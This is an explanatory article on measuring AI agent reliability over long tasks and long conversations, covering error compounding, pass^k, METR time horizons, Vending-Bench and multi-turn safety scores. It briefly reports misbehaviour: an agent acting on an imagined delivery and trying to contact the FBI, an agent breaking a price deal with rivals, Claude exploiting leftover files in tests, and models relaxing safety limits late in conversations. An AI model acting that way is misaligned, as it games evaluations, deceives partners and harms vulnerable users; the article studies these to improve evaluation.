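The hazard can still mislead if some sessions are harder than others. Suppose half the sessions have a 10% risk at every step and half have a 1% risk. The hazard falls from 5.5% at the first step to 2.2% at step 21 because most of the hard sessions have failed by then, even though the risk within each session hasn't changed. Heckman described this problem of heterogeneity for unemployment.

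*Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Ord, May 2025) proposed that agents have a constant hazard on a set of tasks from the research organisation METR, but warned that mixing easy and hard tasks could make the hazard appear to fall. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) withdrew the proposal after a new analysis found a falling hazard for every model. That analysis is good evidence against using p^t to extrapolate to longer tasks. It is weak evidence that an agent becomes more reliable during a run, because it compares success on tasks of different lengths and doesn't follow individual runs step by step.

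### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that needs no planning and almost no knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. Each turn gives one word, and the model adds that word's number to the total so far. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and 57.

Seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

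The models looked up a number or added two numbers almost perfectly when either was the whole task. Adding given numbers to a running total was somewhat harder, and combining that with the lookup was much harder.

Sinha and colleagues also measured turn accuracy, which counts an answer as right if it correctly updates the previous total, even if that total was wrong. A single mistake therefore counts against only the turn where it happens. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, so the chance of a mistake on each turn rose.

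Turn accuracy counts all runs, including those that have already gone wrong, while the hazard of a first error counts only runs with no errors so far. If mistakes cause more mistakes, turn accuracy can therefore fall while the hazard stays flat. An evaluator who plots only the hazard can't see this path dependence.

### Length and earlier mistakes

Turn accuracy could fall because the context gets longer or because it fills up with mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

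When the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1. No earlier mistake could explain that drop, so it is due to length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of planted errors rose. The length was the same in every version, so this additional drop comes from the errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

The two effects responded differently to model size. With a clean history, three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. This is possibly because models learn from the examples in their context, and a history of wrong totals shows them how to get the sum wrong. Larger models are generally better at picking up such patterns.

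This is strong evidence that errors in the history matter, because the experimenters chose the error rate. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect in ordinary use, because the models didn't write the planted answers, and a history in which half the totals are wrong may be very different from anything they would produce.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. These results are from 2025, and the models are well behind those of late 2026, many of which reason by default.

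The reason for the improvement isn't clear. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. The software also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, so they had less history to copy. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. This is puzzling because a model that ignores a wrong total and adds up all the words again will reach the true total, and the published definition of turn accuracy counts that as a wrong update. The models may have used the previous total after all, or the scoring may have differed from the definition.

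In a further test, Gemma3 models asked to think step by step wrote out their working but still became less accurate as the planted errors increased. Deleting a model's earlier reasoning can also help in some tasks and hurt in others. Pai and Xian found that success at the MD5 task collapsed when the software removed earlier reasoning. An evaluator who reports that a model "used reasoning" should therefore also report whether that reasoning stayed in the context.

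### A ledger with three separate scores

A running total combines several skills, so a wrong answer doesn't show which one failed. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored three skills separately in one task. The model, Qwen3-8B without reasoning, processed 400 records one at a time, with its own earlier answers left in the context. For each record it had to:

- write a counter that goes up by one at every step
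- copy a four-character code and add two numbers
- report a duplicate if the code had appeared before

Serval ran this 20 times with different random seeds. The counter was right on all 8,000 lines. Errors in the codes and sums stayed at about 0.4% to 0.5% per step. But the hazard for duplicate recognition rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

The task changed during the run, so that rise doesn't mean the model was getting worse at the same job. Some duplicates repeat a code from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and these can only occur late in a run. For codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The later errors were partly failures to recognise codes from long ago and partly false alarms, which rose from 1 to 39 as the number of codes to remember grew. The fixed-order judging experiment had a similar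 flaw, since its later items also differed from its earlier ones.

The counter was easy to disrupt. It failed in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record. On one machine, the hazard, which measures how often errors start, was only 0.7% per step, but 63% of the lines had a wrong counter because a counter that went wrong rarely recovered.

In a separate 200-step experiment, Serval planted an error around step 100 by adding 10 to one counter value. In the version with no other change, the counter was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later in all 20 runs. In the version with a reminder of the last correct value before every later message, the counter returned to the true value within two steps in all 20 runs.

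The model could add one correctly in both versions. By Sinha and colleagues' definition of turn accuracy, nearly every line after the planted error would count as right, although the counter itself was wrong. That score suits a researcher looking for new errors, who needs to ignore inherited ones. Scoring each line against the true count is also valid, and suits a bookkeeper, who needs the count to be right.

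The reminder has limited practical use because it came from a program that already knew the right answer. One reminder also may not be enough. Serval tried a single reminder in 15 runs where irrelevant text had broken the counter. Eight recovered for at least five steps, but four of those later failed again.

### Twenty runs, not 8,000 lines

If the 8,000 lines were independent, finding no errors would rule out a true error rate above about 0.05% of lines. But a counter that makes a mistake usually stays wrong, so errors would come in long stretches. Zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 17% of runs. At that rate, if the failed runs went wrong halfway through on average, about 8% of all lines would be wrong.

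For the main comparisons, Serval resampled whole runs, as in Schessl's cluster bootstrap, and kept together the runs that used the same seed under different conditions. Counting every error, Serval found that the duplicate-recognition error rate in the second half was 8.9 times the rate in the first, with an interval from 5.2 to 22. The interval is wide because it is based on 20 runs, but it clearly excludes a constant rate.

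A single pass-or-fail score per line would have hidden much of this. In the undisturbed runs, it would have shown the model getting worse with length, but not that the counter never failed. In the disturbed runs, most lines would have failed because of the counter, whether or not the sums were right.

Serval's first scoring program had this problem. It gave each line one label and checked the counter before the sum, so a line with both wrong counted only as a counter error. When Serval inserted a list of the codes already seen, the program hid 38 of the 43 errors in codes and sums on one machine, so the list seemed to make the model better at copying and adding (p = 0.0002). When Serval scored each skill separately, the apparent improvement disappeared (p = 0.71).

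### Wrong answers already in the conversation

Planted errors also affect a model's answers to questions that don't depend on its earlier answers. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, asked ten models a question, inserted a wrong answer as the model's own reply, and then asked the question again, sometimes after repeating the question and wrong answer several times. "Pigeonholing" is their name for the way such a history narrows what a model says next.

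For three small models, average accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks fell with each additional wrong answer:

| Model | No wrong answer | One | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 59% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58% | 48% | 38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41% | 24% | 16% |

Seven small models saw the same planted wrong answer ten times before answering hard science questions with four options each. When they answered wrongly, they chose the planted option 75% to 99% of the time. The figure would be 33% if the planted answer had no influence and the wrong options were equally attractive.

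This result complicates the finding that reasoning solves the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use up to 2,048 tokens to reason, yet its accuracy on spatial puzzles fell from 65% to 38% after two wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 46% to 17% for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering. It fell only from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a drop that could easily be noise with 43 puzzles.

The two experiments aren't directly comparable, though. In the running total, each turn brings a new word, so copying the last answer makes no sense. Nam and colleagues repeat the same question without saying that anything was wrong, and a model might reasonably take that as a request to restate its answer. Part of the drop may therefore come from the model trying to stay consistent rather than from a loss of ability.

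Nam and colleagues expect a model's own mistakes to affect it more than random planted ones, but their data don't establish this. Qwen2.5-3B's score rose from 29% to 37% when it answered the science questions three times in a row with its own replies in the context. But if the score counts a question as solved once any attempt is right, it could not have fallen, so this result doesn't settle the question.

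### Fresh contexts and lasting damage

If a bad history causes errors, removing the history should help. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma3-12B kept its running total correct for longer when the software showed it only the most recent turns. This doesn't separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of length, since a shorter history contains less text and fewer mistakes. Removing older turns also works only because the latest total contains everything the next step needs.

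Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took the idea to its limit with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between three pegs. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system gave every move its own fresh context containing only the information needed for that move, and sampled answers until one led by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of choosing the right move is

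1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With 99% accuracy per vote and a required lead of four votes, the chance of solving the whole puzzle is about 99%, compared with practically zero without voting. This calculation assumes that votes are independent given the position. That is more plausible when the votes come from separate contexts, because votes cast within one conversation could all share the same earlier mistake.

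Steps run in separate contexts still depend on each other if each one starts from the previous step's output. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting and music notation. One instruction might ask the model to split a ledger by type of expense, and the next to merge the parts again. A perfect model would restore the original after each round trip. Every edit ran in a fresh context, so the model received the document its earlier edits had produced but never saw its earlier replies.

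After ten round trips, the three best models had lost about 25% of the content on average. The damage was not gradual. Large drops of at least 10 points in one round trip accounted for about 80% of the loss. From the published shares of runs with at least one such drop, we can calculate the average hazard per round trip:

| Round trips | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
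| 1 | 6.5% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| 2 to 3 | 5.4% | 8.0% | 9.9% |
| 4 to 5 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 9.3% |
| 6 to 7 | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 8 to 10 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 4.7% |

The hazard falls by more than half for all three models, probably because the surviving documents were easier. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python files almost without loss, for example, while documents in most other fields were seriously damaged. Most documents also had fewer than ten different edits, so the later round trips repeated some that the document had already survived. The models couldn't have learned from earlier edits because they had no memory of them.

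### From artificial tasks to real sessions

The artificial tasks show that earlier errors can cause later ones, and that performance can worsen over a long session even without earlier errors. Their error rates don't carry over to other work, and session length alone isn't enough to predict them. An 8-billion-parameter model kept a counter without error for 400 steps, while a model four times its size lost track of a running total within 15 turns.

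They also leave out much of what corrects mistakes in practice. A coding agent sees a failing test, and a user may object to a wrong answer. The formula p^t treats every error as final, which is right for a cryptographic hash but too pessimistic for a program the agent can debug. It may be more accurate for a document that nobody checks.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic settings by reading other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% in a simulated web shop and 48% in a simulated household. These figures make the effect plausible outside the running-total task, but they can't establish how common it is, because the notes don't show whether the agents would have succeeded without their first mistakes.

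## Agent benchmarks that score a whole run

An agent that breaks a program at step 40 and repairs it at step 60 has still completed the task. Many agent benchmarks therefore score only the result of a run. They start each run in a fresh context and let the agent work until it finishes or reaches a limit. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), for example, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of a shop or an airline. A program then checks whether the database is in the one correct final state and whether the agent told the customer the required facts, regardless of the route the conversation took.

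Scoring a whole run makes the session the unit of analysis, so dependence between turns no longer distorts the margin of error. The disadvantage is a small sample. A run of 2,000 messages gives one observation, and evaluators usually do only a few long runs because they are expensive.

### A simulated vending machine business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent has to find wholesalers, order goods by email, stock the machine, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Each of these jobs is easy, but a run can last 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, although it can keep notes. Its score is its final net worth, meaning cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock.

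Each model had five runs, and one person played once. These are some of the results, all for models from early 2025 or before:

| | Mean net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Runs of the same model varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average but increased its net worth in only three of five runs. In its shortest run, it acted as if an order had arrived when it had not, failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed, and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one successful run, and its other four failed within days without a sale.

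Most failures started when the agent treated the expected delivery date as proof that the goods had arrived. It then pursued an imaginary problem instead of checking again later. This looks like path dependence, although Backlund and Petersson didn't test it by editing the early mistake and rerunning the session. A full memory doesn't seem to be the main cause, because Sonnet's sales stopped after 102 days on average, 51 days after its memory filled up.

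### What five runs can establish

For n runs with standard deviation s, the 95% interval for the mean is

mean ± t × s/√n

With five runs, the 95% confidence interval uses a t value of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, because five runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The interval is the mean plus or minus about 1.24 standard deviations (2.78/√5 = 1.24).

Backlund and Petersson show the standard deviations only as shaded bands on a graph, but we can calculate a minimum for Sonnet's. Its worst run ended with $476, and another ended with no more than the initial $500. To reach the published mean, the other three must have averaged at least $3,371. The standard deviation is therefore at least $1,579, and the 95% interval spans at least $257 to $4,179.

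That interval includes o3-mini's mean and the human's result. Sonnet's average was more than twice o3-mini's, but five runs don't establish that Sonnet was better. Its lead is less than 1.9 standard errors, even ignoring the uncertainty in o3-mini's mean. The formula also assumes that results roughly follow a bell curve, but Sonnet's runs either made nothing or did very well. With so few runs, an evaluator should simply publish all five results.

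When two models have five runs each and the same standard deviation, their means must be about 1.46 standard deviations apart for the difference to be significant. The true difference has to be about 2 standard deviations for an evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Narrowing one model's confidence interval to ±0.5 standard deviations takes 18 runs, or about 450 million tokens at the original benchmark's rate.

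The current version still averages five runs per model. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each run now covers a full simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final money balance. Andon Labs, which developed the benchmark, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. A slide from Petersson's talk *Vending-Bench* (2026) lists the length as 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on the slide.

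In Arena, a competitive version, several agents run vending machines in the same market. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon sold below it. Because each agent's prices affect the others' sales, the balances from one market form a cluster. Five runs with three agents each would produce 15 balances but only five independent markets.

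Repeating Vending-Bench can't show how well a model would manage a different business. For that, an evaluator needs other tasks, such as the simulated supermarket and online shops that *AutoVend* (2026) describes.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Benchmarks with many tasks can have a stable average even when individual results are unstable. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make programs run faster, an agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average across three runs, but its score for the whole benchmark varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 coding scenarios. The overall score had a standard deviation of less than 1 point out of 100, but half the scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

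*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) warns that an improvement from 31% to 33%, measured from single runs, could be chance. The paper tested six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software bugs. Runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then led to different solutions.

Two measures describe the consistency that an average score leaves out. A benchmark's pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. It is useful to a programmer who can test several solutions and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the corresponding probability that all k runs succeed, which matters to a shop that wants an agent to treat every customer correctly.

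If a task succeeds in c of n runs, its estimated pass^k is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. This is the share of possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. The estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). With four successes in five runs, pass^3 is 4/10, or 40%. Cubing the 80% success rate would give 51%, and this shortcut is too high on average because lucky results gain more from cubing than unlucky ones lose.

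The average success rate isn't enough to calculate either measure. Suppose half the tasks always succeed and the other half succeed half the time. The average is 75%, and 0.75⁴ would suggest that all four of four runs succeed on 32% of tasks. The correct figure is

(1⁴ + 0.5⁴)/2 = 53%

Anthropic uses the same shortcut to explain pass^k, calculating 0.75³ ≈ 42% for three runs. This is correct only if the agent is equally likely to succeed at every task. Anthropic also describes pass^k as falling to 0% by ten runs, but in our example it would still be about 50%, because half the tasks never fail.

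Real benchmarks show the same gap:

| | One run succeeds | All succeed, if tasks were equally hard | All succeed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, *τ-bench* shop tasks, 8 runs | 61% | 2% | 25% |
| Kimi K3, *E-Bench*, 3 runs | 74% | 40% | 59% |

*E-Bench* (2026) tests agents that use several tools in real products. Kimi K3 succeeded in all three attempts on 59% of tasks, in only some attempts on 29%, and in none on 12%. Its pass@3, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts, is therefore 88%.

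For two runs, the difference between pass^2 and the square of the average success rate is the variance of success rates between tasks, a direct measure of clustering. In the example with easy and difficult tasks, it is 0.625 − 0.5625 = 0.0625. Dividing this by the total variance of a single result, 0.75 × 0.25, gives an intraclass correlation (ICC) of one third.

### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, turn results on many tasks into one number. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, where length means how long a human expert needs. They used 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours, and ran each model about eight times on each. If a task has a continuous score, they convert it to pass or fail using a threshold based on human performance. They then fit the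 curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which that probability is 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

One model's results include about 1,360 runs, but these cluster by task, and the tasks cluster by family, such as variants of one programming problem. The confidence interval therefore comes from a bootstrap with three levels:

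1. Draw task families at random, with replacement.
2. Draw tasks from each chosen family.
3. Draw runs from each chosen task, then fit the curve again.

Kwa and colleagues repeat this 10,000 times to account for luck in both the choice of tasks and the runs. An easy selection of tasks raises every model's horizon, so errors are strongly correlated across models. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend, with horizons doubling every 207 days (interval 166 to 240), than in any single model's horizon.

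Running the same tasks more often would help little. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which every run had the same result in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. METR has since expanded the suite to 228 tasks. A further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

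### Does an agent have a half-life?

Ord initially interpreted the time horizon as a half-life. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should then be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

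The analysis that led Ord to drop the idea in February 2026 used a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale. Its hazard falls when k is below 1, stays constant at 1 and rises above 1. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. For an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon, the two models imply very different horizons at high reliability:

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull with k = 0.6 |
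|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 80% | 39 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 104 seconds | 6 seconds |

METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord notes that its estimate of the 99% horizon is about 20 times higher. We can't determine from the data how long a task these agents can complete with 99% reliability.

Zhao proves that even a perfectly measured horizon curve couldn't show that the hazard falls within tasks, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve when the hazard rises within every task. Repeated runs help because they show how much tasks differ. If a task's hazard is constant, two successful one-hour runs are as likely as one successful two-hour run. So pass^2 for one-hour tasks should equal the single-run success rate for two-hour tasks, provided both lengths have the same mixture of easy and hard tasks. If pass^2 is higher,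 the hazard rises during the task.

In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose results clearly pointed to a falling hazard. For all five of the strongest models in the original data, runs from separate batches pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer data, this held for three of the five models with enough such runs. But when Zhao used only tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated, none of the ten strongest models in the newer data showed a clear rise.

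This method also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption by giving Qwen3-8B chains of simple sums with either 24 or 48 steps. The first 24 steps were identical, but the model got them all right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the drop seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Longer agent tasks may likewise be harder from the start, which would look like a rising hazard in METR's results.

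So we still don't know whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord's half-life is a reasonable rough guide near the 50% horizon, but it hasn't been shown to describe what happens during a run.

### Timeouts, servers and scaffolds

A run can also fail because the server is too slow or runs out of memory. Mustahsan and colleagues list further causes, including rate limits, unstable responses from outside services, and differences in how the test software retries failed requests.

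Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on technical work at the command line, changed its resource limits in version 4.0. Its developers followed a method from *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, a 2026 study by Anthropic. They ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than necessary, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, and agents hit fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. The developers require new runs after any change to these resources, because scores under different limits aren't comparable.

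Faults in the environment can also make separate runs dependent. Anthropic warns that runs sharing a server may all fail when it runs out of memory. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading files left over from earlier runs, even though each run had a fresh context. Such dependence makes repeated runs agree more often, which can inflate both pass^k and Zhao's estimates of a rising hazard.

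Repeating runs averages out random faults but not a fixed setting that favours one model. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context, can have a large effect on the score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. An evaluator could run the model many times with each scaffold and get two precise averages that still differ by 9.5 points.

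Controlling the environment doesn't make agents consistent. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reset its business software to the same state before every run, yet one model's score on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs.

### When to score intermediate steps

A single pass-or-fail result can't distinguish an agent that nearly finished from one that did nothing useful. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, which covers a benchmark of 30 Android programming tasks, also reports a completion rate that measures how close each run came to a full solution. It gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 a pass rate of 40.0% and a completion rate of 80.9%. An earlier entry from Android Developers gives GPT-6 Astra a lower pass rate, 28.0%, but a slightly higher completion rate, 82.2%. The pass-rate intervals, 24% to 56% for Sonnet and 13% to 42% for Astra, overlap widely, so these results don't show which model is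 better on either measure.

An outcome can also reward the wrong behaviour. In Vending-Bench, simulated time advances only when the agent uses a tool, so an agent that stops working also stops paying the daily fee. Sonnet's worst result, $476, is probably from the run in which it tried to contact the FBI. The worst o3-mini run ended with less, $369, but o3-mini didn't necessarily manage its business any worse.

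Scoring intermediate steps brings back the dependence between observations. If an evaluator scores five checkpoints in each of five runs, and the scores within a run have an ICC of 0.5, the 25 scores are equivalent to about eight independent ones. That is more than the five from scoring whole runs, but checkpoint scores measure average progress, which may not be what the evaluator wants to know. For example, a customer who needs a refund gets little benefit from an agent that identifies the right order but doesn't complete the refund.

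Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components but advises against requiring a particular sequence of steps, because agents often find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect. A good checkpoint is therefore a result that every valid approach must produce, such as a working database connection that the final program needs to run.

Checkpoints are most useful when nearly every run fails or nearly every run succeeds, because the outcomes then show little about how the models differ. They are also needed to find out when failures begin. Zhao recommends recording whether a run is still correct at points fixed in advance, and giving agents short and long versions of a task that start with the same steps. A benchmark that already repeats its runs could add this with little extra effort, as long as it still resamples whole tasks when calculating the margin of error.

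## Safety tests of long conversations

Safety tests often count a whole conversation as a failure if any reply in it fails, because a chatbot can't take back a harmful reply to someone in crisis. A coding agent, by contrast, can fix its mistakes before the run ends. The failure rate per conversation can be many times the rate per reply if the failures are spread across many conversations rather than concentrated in a few.

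### From replies to conversations

Suppose 0.1% of a model's replies are harmful and every session has 50 turns. The average session then contains 0.05 harmful replies, and the share of sessions with at least one is

0.05 / average number of harmful replies in a failed session

| How the failures are spread | Sessions with a failure | Chance that a test of 100 sessions finds one |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 replies in a failed session are harmful | 0.1% | 10% |
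| Ten harmful replies per failed session | 0.5% | 39% |
| Independent failures | 4.9% | 99% |
| One harmful reply per failed session | 5% | 99% |

If each reply fails independently with a probability of 0.1%, the share of 50-reply sessions with at least one failure is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. A test that scores individual replies would give 99.9% in all four cases, although one model fails in 50 times as many sessions as another.

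For a given rate of harmful replies, the number of sessions affected is close to its highest when failures are independent of each other. Clustering and path dependence both tend to put several failures in the same session, so fewer sessions fail, but the people in those sessions may be worse off because they get harmful replies repeatedly. An evaluator should therefore report both the share of sessions that fail and the number of harmful replies in each failed session.

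This calculation requires the failure rate of replies throughout real sessions, but a single-turn test measures only first replies. However many prompts it includes, such a test can't detect whether a model becomes less careful as a conversation goes on.

### OpenAI's statement on long conversations

This became a public issue in August 2025, when OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* after cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it gives an answer that goes against the safeguards.

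Even if the risk per reply were constant, longer conversations would fail more often because they contain more replies. If safety training degrades as a conversation goes on, the risk per reply also rises. OpenAI's admission that this may happen is credible because the company had little reason to exaggerate the problem, but it gave no rates.

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model that October. It reported that the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 93% on a set of difficult mental health cases, and from 51% to 98% on cases of emotional reliance. These scores are based on individual completions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also put the model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95%. That figure could refer to conversations or to replies. If 95% of conversations are free of failures, only 5% contain one, but if 95% of replies are acceptable and failures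 are independent, 64% of 20-turn conversations contain at least one failure.

OpenAI's later update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), has a similar problem. It reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it gives no starting rates. The first figure could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. A rate that grows by half can't have started above 67%, so the earlier version must have failed at least a third of the suicide and self-harm tests. (If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, it failed at least half.) The tests were deliberately difficult, so the share of real conversations that went wrong was probably much lower.

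### What system cards count

A system card is a company's description of a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that in single-turn tests, 98.43% (±0.30 points) of replies to clearly harmful requests were harmless. It gives no equivalent score for multi-turn tests. For those, Anthropic generated thousands of conversations, used grading rubrics to pick out possible violations, and had people review those violations. It reports that the model performed much like its predecessor and that lengthy conversations sometimes led to responses that were "not clearly harmless", but readers can't tell whether "sometimes" means one conversation in ten or one in a thousand.

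OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent. A single-turn test can't include such cases. The main measure in this part of the card is the share of safe completions, so the score apparently counts individual replies, each given after a conversation. This measures whether the model responds safely at a given point, but not whether it would have failed earlier. OpenAI reports significant gains on these conversations but doesn't give their length or the margin of error.

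OpenAI built its broader benchmark of difficult conversations around cases that existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. This selection also tends to make a new model look better than it is, for the same reason that reruns of Li and colleagues' failed conversations would probably go better even without an edit.

For Claude Fable 5.1, also from September 2026, Anthropic publishes scores for both kinds of test. The single-turn score is the share of replies that are harmless, and the multi-turn score is the share of conversations in which the model behaves appropriately throughout. Another Claude model plays the user, following a persona and objectives written by policy experts. Anthropic tests the model through the API, the interface for developers, with no system prompt, and on claude.ai, its consumer service, with a near-final version of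 the real one:

| | API, replies | API, conversations | claude.ai, replies | claude.ai, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% ± 0.34 | 60% ± 14 | 100% | 94% ± 7 |
| Child safety | 99.90% ± 0.15 | 84% ± 6 | 99.98% ± 0.05 | 100% |

(Each subject has its own grading rubric for conversations, so the 60% and the 84% aren't comparable with each other.)

Extra chances to fail probably don't fully explain the gap between 99.30% in the single-turn test and 60% in the multi-turn test. If every reply carried the same independent 0.7% risk as in the single-turn test, a conversation would need about 73 turns for the success rate to fall to 60%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of turns alongside the scores, but the conversations are probably shorter than that.

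The grading also differs, because a reply can be harmless but still inappropriate. Anthropic's experts noted that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping, in replies that otherwise discouraged it and directed the user to human support. A conversation can therefore fail without containing dangerous instructions. But the experts also found, across several subjects, that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, which only a multi-turn test can reveal. To separate the effect of the grading from that of the additional turns, an evaluator could apply the same rubric to every reply and record the turn of the first failure.

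The system prompt makes a large difference. The gap between 60% and 94% is more than twice its margin of error. Claude.ai users get the better-protected version, while users of other companies' apps built on the same model depend on those companies' instructions and safeguards.

Here is how the tests compare:

| Test | What the score counts | Length given with the score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
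| Claude Opus 4, single-turn | Replies | One turn | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4, multi-turn | No score | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, conversations about self-harm and violence | Apparently replies | No | None described |
| Claude Fable 5.1, single-turn | Replies | One turn | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, multi-turn | Conversations | No | Yes |

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 with a new card, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews.

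Comparisons between companies still mostly use single requests. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched in December, combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. It concentrates on harms with no legitimate use and leaves out areas where context matters a lot. Scoring each request separately is reasonable for these harms, since such requests are often recognisable on their own. But a high score is weak evidence about how a model treats someone whose distress becomes clear only gradually.

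### How many conversations a margin represents

The margins also indicate the size of the tests. If they are 95% margins, ±14 points around 60% corresponds to about 50 independent conversations. The scores are consistent with this number, since 60% would be 30 out of 50 and 94% would be 47. The same calculation gives the equivalent of about 2,300 independent replies for the single-turn score of 99.30%.

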